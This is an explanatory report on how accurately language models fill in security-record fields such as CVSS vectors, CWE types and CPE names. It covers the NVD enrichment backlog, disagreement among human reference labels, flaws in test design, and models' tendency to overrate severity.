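# Accuracy and Error Detection in Security Records Written by Language Models

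## What a security record contains and who relies on it

A security record is an entry about a threat or a flaw in software or hardware, laid out in fixed fields so that both people and programs can use it. The best-known kind is the CVE record, the public entry for one known vulnerability. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a programme that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors and the MITRE Corporation maintains. Each CVE record has a unique identifier, a prose description, and fields such as the affected versions, the severity and the type of weakness. Scanners and patching tools read those fields directly, often without anyone reading the description.

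Until recently, people filled in nearly all of these fields. Language models now draft some entire records and fill in parts of others. Their accuracy and the consequences of their errors vary greatly from field to field, so it helps to start with one real record.

### The Log4Shell record

Log4Shell is the nickname of a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that a very large number of programs use to write their logs. Log4j treated certain text inside a log message as an instruction to look something up on another server. An attacker who could get such text into a log, for instance by typing it into a login box, could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, published the official entry on 10 December 2021. That entry, the CVE Program's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), has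 these main fields:

| Field | Value for Log4Shell | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2021-44228 | Apache |
| State | Published | Apache |
| Description | Five sentences on the flaw, its effect and the fixes | Apache |
| Affected versions | 2.0-beta9 up to 2.15.0, except patched releases in the 2.3 and 2.12 series | Apache |
| Weakness types | CWE-502, CWE-400, CWE-20 | Apache |
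| Severity in words | "critical" | Apache |
| CVSS vector | Eight coded ratings, starting with AV:N/AC:L | CISA |
| CVSS score | 10 out of 10 | CISA |
| Exploitation | Active | CISA |
| References | More than fifty links | Almost all Apache |

Apache acted here as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign CVE identifiers and publish the records. Many CNAs are software suppliers, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) also admit open-source projects, independent researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public, that CNA has 72 hours to respond. The organisation that writes a record is therefore often the one that knows the code best, but it also has some interest in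 how bad the flaw looks.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) vector is a set of eight ratings that a fixed formula turns into a score from 0 to 10. For Log4Shell, CISA's analysts judged that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network (AV:N), with no special conditions (AC:L), no account on the target (PR:N) and no action by a victim (UI:N). They also judged that the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component (S:C) and that the possible losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high (C:H, I:H and A:H). CISA also recorded that attackers were exploiting the flaw and could automate the attack, and that the flaw had been in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue since the day of publication.

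The CWE numbers come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a hierarchical list of types of software weakness. Apache chose three of them: deserialization of untrusted data, uncontrolled resource consumption and improper input validation.

One important field is missing from the official entry altogether. A scanner needs a product name in a standard form, and the usual form is a CPE name, from the Common Platform Enumeration. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, copies CVE records, normally within an hour, and adds CPE names to some of them. CVELogic's *CVE-2021-44228*, an unofficial page about the flaw, lists this one among the affected products:

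`cpe:2.3:o:siemens:6bk1602-0aa12-0tp0_firmware:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

In the CPE entry, the "o" marks an operating system or firmware, the vendor and product follow, and the asterisks stand for "any". A separate limit restricts the match to versions before 2.7.0. Apache's own product field lists only Log4j, but the CPE list also includes a Siemens device whose owner may never have heard of the library.

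This later work on a record is called enrichment. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes it as a set sequence of steps. An analyst reads and tags the references, searches the web for other public information, picks a CWE from a shortened list, assigns a CVSS vector if the record has none, and builds the CPE statement. A second experienced team member then checks the result. The NVD keeps its own status for each entry, separate from the CVE state. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, a record can be "Published" on the CVE List while its NVD status is "Awaiting Enrichment" or "Not Scheduled".

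### What software does with the fields

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST counted about 300,000 unique NVD users in the 30 days to 7 April 2026. Together they downloaded an average of 22 terabytes a day, much of which presumably goes straight into other software.

The draft *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*, from the CVE Program's Consumer Working Group, lists 47 tasks that users of CVE records perform with the data. The group calls matching records to the products an organisation actually has "the foundational consumer task". In practice, a scanner compares an inventory of installed software with the CPE names and version limits in each record. Matches go into a queue of things to fix, which the security team or another program sorts by CVSS score, evidence of exploitation,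 or both. US civilian agencies have a legal deadline of two weeks to fix vulnerabilities listed in the exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue.

Errors in different fields therefore do different amounts of harm. If somebody rated Log4Shell's scope as unchanged instead of changed, its score would drop from 10 to 9.8, and nobody would patch it any later. The same error on a moderately severe flaw could push its score below a threshold and delay the fix by months. A missing product name is worse than either, because the scanner doesn't report the flaw and it never enters the queue. An invented product name has the same effect, since it matches nothing in any inventory, but the record looks complete.

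Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable software identifier, which he called the programme's most important problem. Jerry Gamblin, a vulnerability-data analyst, told the software security company Socket that the programme formally requires only three fields in a record.

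### Copying, choosing, calculating, judging

Whoever fills in a record, person or model, does four rather different jobs.

Some fields only need copying from a source: the identifier, the links, the supplier's name for its product, and the version numbers in an advisory. A checker can look up the correct value in that source.

Other fields require a choice from a fixed list. The CWE field is the clearest example, but reference tags also work this way, as do CPE names when the product already has an entry in the CPE dictionary. The source seldom contains the answer explicitly. An advisory describes what the code does wrong, and the author has to find the category that fits.

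Few fields in a security record can be calculated. The main ones are the CVSS score and the severity band, which follows from the score. Ordinary software calculates both exactly, so there is no good reason to let a language model do it.

Other parts of a record require judgement. Each CVSS rating is chosen from a short list, but deciding whether an attack needs "special conditions" takes an opinion about how the software is used in practice. A CNA also uses judgement before any fields are filled in, when it decides whether a report describes one vulnerability or several. Under the CVE Program's rules, a buffer overflow that happens only after an integer overflow should count as one vulnerability with it, while two flaws that a developer could fix independently should get two identifiers. Some CNAs bundle them anyway. In the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for September,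 members noted that scoring, scanning and incident response all work better with one vulnerability per identifier, and they asked for the rule to change from "should" to "must". Even if a model fills in every field of a bundled record carefully, the record will be confusing, because no single score or weakness type fits two different flaws.

### Five kinds of error

A field can fail in five ways, and Log4Shell supplies an example of each.

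- A malformed value breaks the rules of its format, such as a CVSS vector with seven ratings instead of eight. Software that reads the field may reject it or crash.
- A wrong value has a legal form and is still not the right one. Rating the attack complexity of Log4Shell as high gives a perfectly valid vector and a score of 9.0.
- An invented value has no support in the source or in the world: a link to an advisory that nobody published, say, or a CPE name for a product that does not exist. Many people call this a hallucination.
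- An omission is a fact that is in the source and belongs in the record but is not there. Apache's description excludes the patched releases 2.3.1, 2.12.2 and 2.12.3. A model that kept the overall range and dropped the exceptions would raise false alarms for everyone who had installed them.
- A contradiction is a pair of values that cannot both be true.

The boundary between wrong and invented values is not always sharp. Suppose an advisory gives no version numbers and a model supplies the correct ones from its training data. The numbers are correct, so they are not inventions, but nobody can confirm them from the advisory alone.

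The official record contains a contradiction that no model introduced. Apache's description gives the affected range as 2.0-beta9 "through 2.15.0", but its version field marks 2.15.0 as unaffected. Version 2.15.0 switched the dangerous feature off by default, and 2.16.0 removed it. NIST's *CVE-2021-45046*, the entry for a follow-up flaw, reports that the fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete in certain non-default configurations. A person can work out from this history why the description and the version field differ. A scanner that reads only the version field will pass a machine running 2.15.0, but a model that takes the range from the description will flag it. A test that scores the model against the version field will then count its answer as an error.

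Threat intelligence has the same five problems in a different form. Security teams convert prose reports on attackers into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format made of typed objects and the relationships between them. If a report described a criminal group that used Log4Shell to install a cryptocurrency-mining program, the STIX version would have one object each for the group, the program and the vulnerability. Separate relationship objects would record that the group uses the program and targets the vulnerability. These relationships are another source of error, because an author can get all three objects right and still link the wrong two or reverse the direction of a link. Omissions are also harder to see than in a CVE record, where a missing CVSS vector leaves a visible gap. If a STIX file has nine objects when the report supports twelve, nothing in the file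 shows that three are missing.

### Why models are doing this work

Vulnerabilities are being reported faster than people can describe them. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025.

The NVD's analysts, who are contractors, generally kept up until their contract lapsed in February 2024 and enrichment all but stopped. CISA had also declined to renew its funding, which had covered about half of the NVD's budget the year before. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General later calculated that meeting this deadline would have required enriching about 6,200 records a month. NIST had never managed more than 5,000, and even a fully trained team with no other duties would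 have reached only about 5,300. The backlog grew from around 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025, despite a year in which analysts enriched nearly 42,000, more than in any previous year.

Severity scoring and writing CPE statements took up an estimated 80% of the enrichment time, and CPE is the slower of the two. Even large vendors struggle with the format, so NVD analysts have to redo the vendors' entries. CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024 but stopped writing CPE statements that December, partly because they took so long. NIST has been the only government source of CPE statements since then.

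On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. It aims to enrich those in CISA's catalogue within one business day. Every other CVE still gets an NVD entry, but NIST labels it lowest priority and schedules no work on it. NIST also moved the backlog from before March 2026 into "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has already given one. Users can request an exception by email. NIST conceded that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

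Because of the decision about scores, many records now carry only one severity rating from one author, whether a person or a model. NIST's separate score used to provide a second opinion on the CNA's. NIST officials told the inspectors that submitters' scores may be biased, but they produced no evidence of it. The inspectors thought the analysts' time was better spent elsewhere, which may well be right as a matter of budgeting.

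The number of CVEs has since exceeded the forecasts. In May 2026 the inspectors expected the year's total to pass 60,000. In November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported that the count was above 67,000 by mid-September and forecast to reach 96,000 for the full year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported the day before that the total was already past 100,000. That is more than 9,000 a month, while the NVD's analysts have never handled as many as 5,000 in a month. O'Flaherty attributes much of the growth to AI-assisted research, so models are adding to the records that need analysis as well as helping to analyze them.

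NIST told the inspectors that it was exploring automated severity scoring, and in April it promised "automated systems and workflow enhancements". *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered vulnerability research. Users of the unscheduled records have less time to wait. They can analyse the flaws themselves, buy the data from a commercial supplier, or have a language model fill in the missing data.

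## How accuracy is measured when experts disagree

Anyone who uses a model to fill in missing fields needs to know how often it is right. The usual test takes records that people have already completed, hides some fields from the model, and compares its answers with the human ones, which are called reference labels. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding how far to trust these labels.

### The measures

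| Measure | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Field accuracy | Records with the field correct ÷ all records | Fields with a single value |
| Exact match | Records with every field in a set correct ÷ all records | CVSS vectors, whole records |
| Precision | Correct items in the model's list ÷ all items in the model's list | List fields |
| Recall | Correct items in the model's list ÷ all items in the reference list | List fields |
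| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | List fields |
| Mean absolute error | Average of (model's score − reference score), ignoring the sign | Numerical scores |
| Mean signed error | Average of (model's score − reference score), keeping the sign | Numerical scores |
| Cohen's kappa | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Any two raters |

Apache gave Log4Shell three weakness types: CWE-502, CWE-400 and CWE-20. Suppose a model lists CWE-502 and CWE-20 but adds CWE-79 (cross-site scripting) and CWE-89 (SQL injection). Two of its four items are correct, so its precision is 50%. It found two of Apache's three, so its recall is 67%, and its F1 is 57%. A more cautious model that lists only CWE-502 has a precision of 100%, a recall of 33% and an F1 of 50%. Low precision indicates wrong or invented items, and low recall indicates omissions. The two F1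 scores are close even though the first model's errors are mostly wrong additions and the second's are all omissions, so a study that reports only F1 leaves out the kind of error a model makes, which is what users most need to know.

Precision also depends on how complete the reference list is. If a model adds a correct item that the analyst overlooked, the item still counts as an error.

For scores, mean absolute error measures the average size of a model's errors, while mean signed error shows whether its scores are too high or too low on average. If a model scores one flaw two points too high and another two points too low, its mean absolute error is 2 and its mean signed error is 0. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Dixit, Dong and Li, 2026) reports an absolute error of 0.85 points and a signed error of +0.33 for its best model, so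 that model's scores were too high on average.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If two people each answer "low" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of records (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two analysts who also answer "low" 90% of the time but agree on 91% of records are halfway between chance and perfect agreement, so their kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters. A low value doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is wrong. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports kappas of about zero between CVSS and three other scoring systems, one of which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. CVSS rates severity, and attackers may not exploit a severe flaw, so there is no strong reason to expect those two systems to agree.

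### From single ratings to whole vectors

Dixit and her co-authors at Stanford ran their test in October 2026. Their best model, a small one fine-tuned on NVD records, got 87.5% of CVSS components right on a random sample of 2,000 records. Each vector has eight components, so the model made an average of one mistake per record. It got 48.0% of vectors fully correct, compared with the 0.875⁸, or about 34%, expected if mistakes were independent and equally likely on every component.

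The gap shows that mistakes cluster in some records, which leaves more records with none. Differences in difficulty between the components can't explain the gap. The model was least accurate on privileges required, at 78.8% on the full test set, but the product of eight accuracies with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Unequal difficulty would therefore lower the expected share of records with no mistakes below 34%.

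The same pattern appears in all 36,325 test records, where component accuracy was 87.9%:

| Wrong components in the vector | Expected if mistakes were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 48.8% |
| One | 39.2% | 25.5% |
| Two | 18.9% | 12.7% |
| Three or more | 6.2% | 13.0% |

A single misreading can make several ratings wrong. A record for RoboDK, a program for robots, describes a buffer overflow that may crash the application. NIST rated this as only a minor loss of availability. The model gave it the full impact of a typical buffer overflow, so it got confidentiality, integrity and availability wrong. Thin descriptions also cause errors. Dixit and colleagues found an exact-match rate of 42.0% for the shortest quarter of descriptions and 55.5% for the longest.

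In the 2,000-record sample, 52% of generated vectors had at least one mistake, and those vectors averaged 1.9 mistakes each. A reviewer who finds one wrong rating in a vector should therefore recheck the other seven. Exact match can understate a model's practical accuracy, since about half of the vectors with one wrong rating still led to the right severity band.

### What the reference labels are worth

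All of these figures depend on the assumption that the reference label is correct. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General ran a small test of that assumption in its May 2026 evaluation of the NVD. The inspectors drew 72 vulnerabilities at random and divided them among three of their own cybersecurity specialists, so that each vulnerability received two analyses. The two analyses produced the same vector for 8 (12%) of the 69 vulnerabilities for which they completed the exercise.

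The inspectors then tried an AI model and found a similar level of inconsistency. They don't name the model, give its figures or say whether it disagreed with the specialists or with itself, so this is weak evidence about models.

Two specialists can agree on most of a vector and still seldom produce the same one, so the 12% agreement between people on whole vectors is less extreme than it looks. If disagreements were independent across components, it would correspond to about 76% agreement on each component. The sample is small, so the true rate of whole-vector agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 21%.

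NIST replied that the result was an example of why the NVD provides a score. It wrote that its analysts receive several months of training and that "all scores are double-checked to ensure normalization." The objection is fair because the inspectors tested their own staff, so 12% is not an estimate of how often NVD analysts agree. But NIST's reply did not include an agreement rate for them. Training and checking can also make analysts apply the same conventions even if those conventions are wrong. The inspectors pointed out that NVD analysts see only public information, while a supplier may know more.

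A larger study suggests that the problem is not confined to three inspectors. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS in their work. Each participant scored four of eight cases, and the researchers focused on ratings that experienced scorers had said cause arguments. Participants disagreed most about Scope, with about 60% choosing "unchanged" and 40% "changed" on each of five vulnerabilities.

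Participants also split over a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which malicious code sits on a web page and runs when somebody opens it. Only 58% said the attack requires action by a victim. In the official CVSS examples, it does, because the victim has to visit the page. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random choices would produce. The result was 0.02, where 1 means perfect agreement.

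Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same cases again. In all, 68% of them changed the severity of at least one:

| Case | Same severity | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious file in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie protection | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

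Participants changed 51 of their 118 ratings (43%) when they repeated the evaluation. Ratings rose about as often as they fell, so this looks like noise rather than a general change of view. Two of the cases are missing precautions, which some participants thought CVSS should not score at all, but ratings of the two genuine vulnerabilities changed almost as often (25 of 59, against 26 of 59). The rate for ordinary records may well be lower, because Wunder and colleagues chose the harder of two similar vulnerabilities for each group to repeat.

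Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy in the survey. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, and about 30% of participants had never read them. This partly supports NIST's reply, since training in a common set of rules probably helps. Nobody has published a figure for how much it helps at the NVD.

Organisations disagree too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the vectors that the NVD and the CNAs had given to the same records up to January 2025. In 26,931 of 43,997 records, or 61%, the vectors differed and led to different scores. The comparison omits records where NVD analysts left only the CNA's score because they had no alternative to offer, so the figure probably overstates the disagreement.

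Some of the differences are legitimate. A Linux distributor that switches on extra protection by default can correctly rate a flaw as less severe than the project that wrote the code. Sources that agree can also be wrong. For a flaw in runC, a tool for running software containers, the NVD and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, published identical vectors that said an attacker needs no privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack said it needs root privileges inside the container, and rated the privileges required as high. A model that gave the analysts' answer would be marked wrong on that metric against either published label.

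The NVD is also sometimes inconsistent with itself. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft records with the same description, weakness type and product, and found that the NVD had given different vectors within 62 of 159 groups. A model that sees only those fields, and gives the same answer to the same input, cannot get every record in such a group right. The highest possible exact-match score against these labels is therefore below 100%, but its exact value is unknown.

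Measured accuracy also depends on whose labels a test uses. When Zhang and her co-authors rebuilt CVSS-BERT, an older language model for scoring vulnerabilities, and tested it against each CNA separately, its accuracy on user interaction fell by about 40% for Wordfence, a CNA that often disagrees with the NVD about that rating. The choice of labels also helps explain why the Stanford model matched the NVD's vector 48% of the time, while the inspectors' specialists matched each other 12% of the time. The model had learned from 40,000 NVD records and could pick up NIST's habits. Its score shows that it can predict what NIST would write, which is useful, but not that it understands vulnerabilities better than a specialist does.

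Some evidence suggests that the labels are becoming more consistent. The share of CNAs whose median record differs from the NVD's in at least one component fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% afterwards, and Zhang and her co-authors think better descriptions may be responsible. However, this calculation counts a record without an NVD score as an agreement. According to the Office of Inspector General, NIST decided in June 2025 to stop scoring vulnerabilities that already had a score, although it did not make this a formal policy and was still scoring some of them in December. Part of the fall may therefore come from records that NIST did not score.

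When two labels for a vulnerability's weakness type differ, often neither is wrong. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, built an automated tool that reads the advisory, the patch and the code, and compared its choices with the NVD's labels for 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities. The labels matched exactly in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4%, the NVD's label was a defensible alternative, because categories in the CWE list overlap. Only 3.6% contradicted the evidence. These shares are approximate, as the tool chose the correct label for only 85 of 100 hand-checked vulnerabilities. Still, a test that accepts only exact matches would count the defensible labels as errors, along with those that contradict the evidence.

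### How a test can overstate accuracy

Even with perfect labels, a badly designed test can make a model look much more accurate than it is. Many CVE descriptions are nearly identical, because the same flaw turns up in several packages or because a supplier writes from a template. If a researcher randomly splits the records into training and test sets, near-copies end up in both. The model can then do well by matching text it has already seen.

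Dixit and colleagues avoided this by training on records from 2022 and 2023 and testing on records from 2024. The model got 48.8% of vectors exactly right for 2024, compared with 63.9% on 1,000 records from the training years that they had kept out of the training data. Near-duplicates may not account for the whole 15-point gap, because products and scoring habits change from year to year and the researchers had used those 1,000 records to choose the final version of the model. But a security team that wants to fill in next month's records should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

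Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and warned that results from random splits of data from a single period are a poor guide to future performance. They also found that labels, splits and definitions of success vary so much that figures from different papers do not measure the same thing. Only six of the 23 studies got full marks for reporting their results clearly and reproducibly.

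A model may also remember the answer. The NVD is public, so language models have probably been trained on its records, and an identifier such as CVE-2021-44228 can let a model recall the matching record. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, tested the effect of adding different fields to the prompt for 1,000 records from 2024. The weakness type and product names made little difference, but the CVE identifier brought a large improvement. The researchers call this improvement misleading because the models were retrieving known vectors instead of working them out. Retrieval doesn't help with a new vulnerability that nobody has scored yet.

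Removing the identifier doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a well-known flaw from its description. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) acknowledges that its test includes vulnerabilities that predate the knowledge cutoffs of all the language models it used. It is safer to test on records newer than the model's training data. The Stanford test meets this condition, as its model's original training data reportedly ended in October 2023.

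The last problem is that some answers are much more common than others. Jafarikhah and colleagues compared six models on more than 31,000 records, using the vectors in the CVE List as reference labels. Attack complexity was "low" in 83.85% of the records, so a program that always answered "low" would be 83.85% accurate. GPT-5 was 84.66% accurate, and the other five models were less accurate than that program would be.

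GPT-5 is now more than a year old, but the correction applies to any model. In this table, the last column divides the model's gain over the constant answer by the largest gain possible:

| Component | Always the commonest value | GPT-5 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 70% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 65% |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 56% |
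| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 56% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 47% |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 44% |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 27% |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 5% |

GPT-5's raw accuracy is lowest on the availability component and third highest on attack complexity. However, the model does reasonably well on availability compared with always giving the same answer, while on attack complexity it does almost no better than that baseline.

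F1 can expose this problem, but only if the researcher averages it correctly. For a field with a fixed set of values, a researcher can calculate a separate F1 for each value. A program that always answers "low" has an F1 of 0.91 for "low" and 0 for "high". The plain average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.46, which makes the failure obvious. Jafarikhah and colleagues instead weighted each value's F1 by how common the value is. With that weighting, always answering "low" scores 0.76, and five of the six models scored 0.77 or 0.78.

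In the Stanford data, the model got 60.5% of components and 2.4% of whole vectors right before fine-tuning. A program that always chose the most common value for each component would get about 62% of components right. It would give every vulnerability the same vector, which has a score of 9.8. Since 10.5% of the NVD's 2024 records have that score, the program could get up to about a tenth of vectors exactly right without reading any descriptions.

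## Severity scores: how often and in which direction models err

Severity scores help set the order of repairs, so the direction of a model's errors matters as well as their number. If a model scored every flaw one point too high, that order would hardly change. But if it scored serious flaws correctly and also rated minor ones as serious, engineers would spend time on the minor ones while serious ones waited.

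### The eight ratings

The CVSS formula adds a part for how easy an attack is to a part for how much damage it does. Jafarikhah and colleagues give the first part as:

8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each rating has a fixed weight. For privileges required, "none" has a weight of 0.85 and "high" has 0.27 (0.50 if the scope is "changed"). The ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability determine the second part, and the version of the formula depends on the scope.

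The most common critical score is 9.8, which results from the most severe value for every rating except scope. This table starts from that vector and changes one rating at a time:

| Rating | What the analyst has to decide | Change | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where can the attacker be? | Network to local | 8.4 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on special conditions? | Low to high | 8.1 |
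| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None to high | 7.2 |
| User interaction | Does somebody else have to do something? | None to required | 8.8 |
| Scope | Can the damage pass beyond what the vulnerable component controls? | Unchanged to changed | 10 |
| Confidentiality | How much can the attacker read? | High to none | 9.1 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | High to none | 9.1 |
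| Availability | How badly can the attacker disrupt the service? | High to none | 9.1 |

A description often gives the attack vector and the user interaction almost explicitly, with phrases such as "a remote attacker" or "when a user opens a crafted file". Privileges are harder to rate because many descriptions only imply them. One record in the Stanford test describes a "malicious user" who can create an account on a storage system through a "remote administrative service". NIST took "administrative" to mean that the attacker needs high privileges and scored the flaw 7.2. The model rated the privileges as "none", got the other seven ratings right, and scored the flaw 9.8. Privileges required has the largest effect in the table, and Dixit and colleagues found that it was the wrong rating in 38% of the vectors with exactly one mistake.

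To rate impact, a model has to judge what an attacker gains in practice. To rate scope, it has to know which component has authority over which resources, which a short description rarely covers. The Stanford model was more than 90% accurate on attack complexity, but, as with GPT-5, most of that accuracy comes from how common "low" is, so it doesn't show that the metric is easy to rate.

### Three tests of older models

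Dixit's and Jafarikhah's teams gave models the short descriptions in CVE records. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) used the much longer reports that outside researchers send to bug bounty programmes, which pay them for finding flaws.

| Study | Input | Reference labels | Language models | Newest model in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | 36,325 descriptions from 2024 | NVD | Phi-3.5-mini, before and after fine-tuning | August 2024 |
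| Jafarikhah and colleagues | More than 31,000 descriptions from 2019 to 2024 | CVE List | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 | August 2025 |
| Feng and colleagues | 240 bug bounty reports | Vectors agreed between supplier and researcher | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, two Llama 3.1 models, Qwen2.5, Gemma, Mistral | January 2025 |

Phi-3.5-mini, a model small enough to run on a laptop, put 69.9% of the test records in the right severity band after two and a half hours of fine-tuning on a single Apple chip. Always answering "medium" would get 48.6% right. The researchers also trained conventional classifiers on TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give more weight to words that are rare in other descriptions. Training and testing all of these classifiers took nine minutes in total, and the best one got 67.1% right, 2.8 percentage points less than the language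 model.

The model mostly erred by scoring flaws too high. It rated 7,568 of the test records critical, while NIST rated 4,800 critical. It found 77% of the critical flaws, but fewer than half of its critical ratings were correct. It rated only 11.4% of the low-severity flaws as low, and its scores for them were off by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 0.5 for critical ones. One low-severity flaw caused Mattermost, a workplace chat program, to create two login sessions instead of one. NIST scored it 3.5, but the model got five of the eight ratings that determine the score wrong and scored it 9.8.

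The distribution of the model's ratings suggests a simple reason for the upward bias:

| Rating | Most common value | NVD | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 76.2% | 79.2% |
| Attack complexity | Low | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Privileges required | None | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| User interaction | None | 66.1% | 64.1% |
| Scope | Unchanged | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| Confidentiality | High | 48.8% | 56.0% |
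| Integrity | High | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Availability | High | 48.8% | 55.3% |

In every row except scope, the most common value is also the most severe. A model that chooses the most common value when a description is vague will therefore tend to score too high, and this model chose it too often for every rating except user interaction. The bias isn't specific to language models. When the main word-count classifier predicted each rating separately, it rated 7,755 records critical, slightly more than the language model did.

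Low-severity flaws made up less than 2% of the training data, so neither method had many to learn from. Giving rare categories more weight during training raised a word-count classifier's recognition of them to 19.2%. The researchers did not try the equivalent for the language model.

Jafarikhah's team used general-purpose models without fine-tuning. They prompted each model to act as a security expert and fill in the eight ratings, and they included two worked examples, which did better in a trial than none, five or ten. GPT-5 was the most accurate, averaging 79.0% across the eight ratings, and Llama was the least, at 65.8%. Always choosing the most common value for each rating would get 57.4%.

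All six models beat that baseline on seven of the ratings, though some only narrowly. All of them were least accurate on availability, at 51% to 68%. For most, the next hardest was privileges required or one of the other impact ratings. Gemini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on attack vector (89.4% against 88.0%), and GPT-5 led on every other rating.

The study does not report whether the resulting scores were too high or too low on average, but several common mistakes would raise them. Models often rated user interaction as "none" when the label was "required", and some chose "network" too often. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain a few of its errors, it answered that ambiguous wording had led it to assume low complexity and no privileges. A model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, but this one matches the pattern in the Stanford data.

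The researchers sent records in batches of 20, which could have affected the results. Ullah and colleagues cite a study in which models' severity judgements shifted with the other reports in the batch, so a team that scores records one at a time might get somewhat different answers.

The two studies differ on whether longer descriptions help. Jafarikhah's team found no strong correlation between length and accuracy, while the Stanford model did worst on the shortest descriptions. Some of these contain little more than a product name and a type of flaw, so the model has to guess nearly everything. With descriptions ordered from shortest to longest, the model's share of correct severity bands stopped rising after the third quarter (74.4%, against 73.9% for the longest quarter). A correlation coefficient can miss a gain that levels off like this.

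### Why bug reports lead to inflated scores

Full bug reports supply information that short descriptions lack, but Feng and colleagues found that they introduce another problem for severity scoring. Researchers usually earn more for a severe flaw, so their reports often dwell on what an attacker could do with it.

All 240 reports came from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. The team tested eight models with up to four kinds of prompt, in 30 combinations. The best two combinations each put 49.58% of reports in the right severity band. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17%, and a word-count method was right for 42.92%. Fine-tuning raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers chose its settings using the same 240 reports, so the model would probably do worse on new ones.

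Models scored between 45.4% and 91.0% of reports too high, depending on the combination, and at most 47.9% too low. A few combinations may have erred about equally in both directions, but most clearly scored too high more often than too low. Between 5% and 42% of ratings were wrong by at least two bands, such as a low-severity flaw rated high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

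The word-count methods, which did not share this bias, put most reports in the medium band and never correctly identified a critical one. The usual-answer explanation therefore can't fully explain the results, so the researchers looked for other causes by reading the models' reasoning on four reports.

**Models sometimes count possible damage as actual damage.** One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and suggested that the attacker could then plant login keys or a malicious script. The agreed rating for confidentiality was "none", because the flaw itself discloses no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated it "high". DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let an attacker run code, and that running code would expose data. Both steps are plausible, but the report demonstrated only that an attacker could overwrite files.

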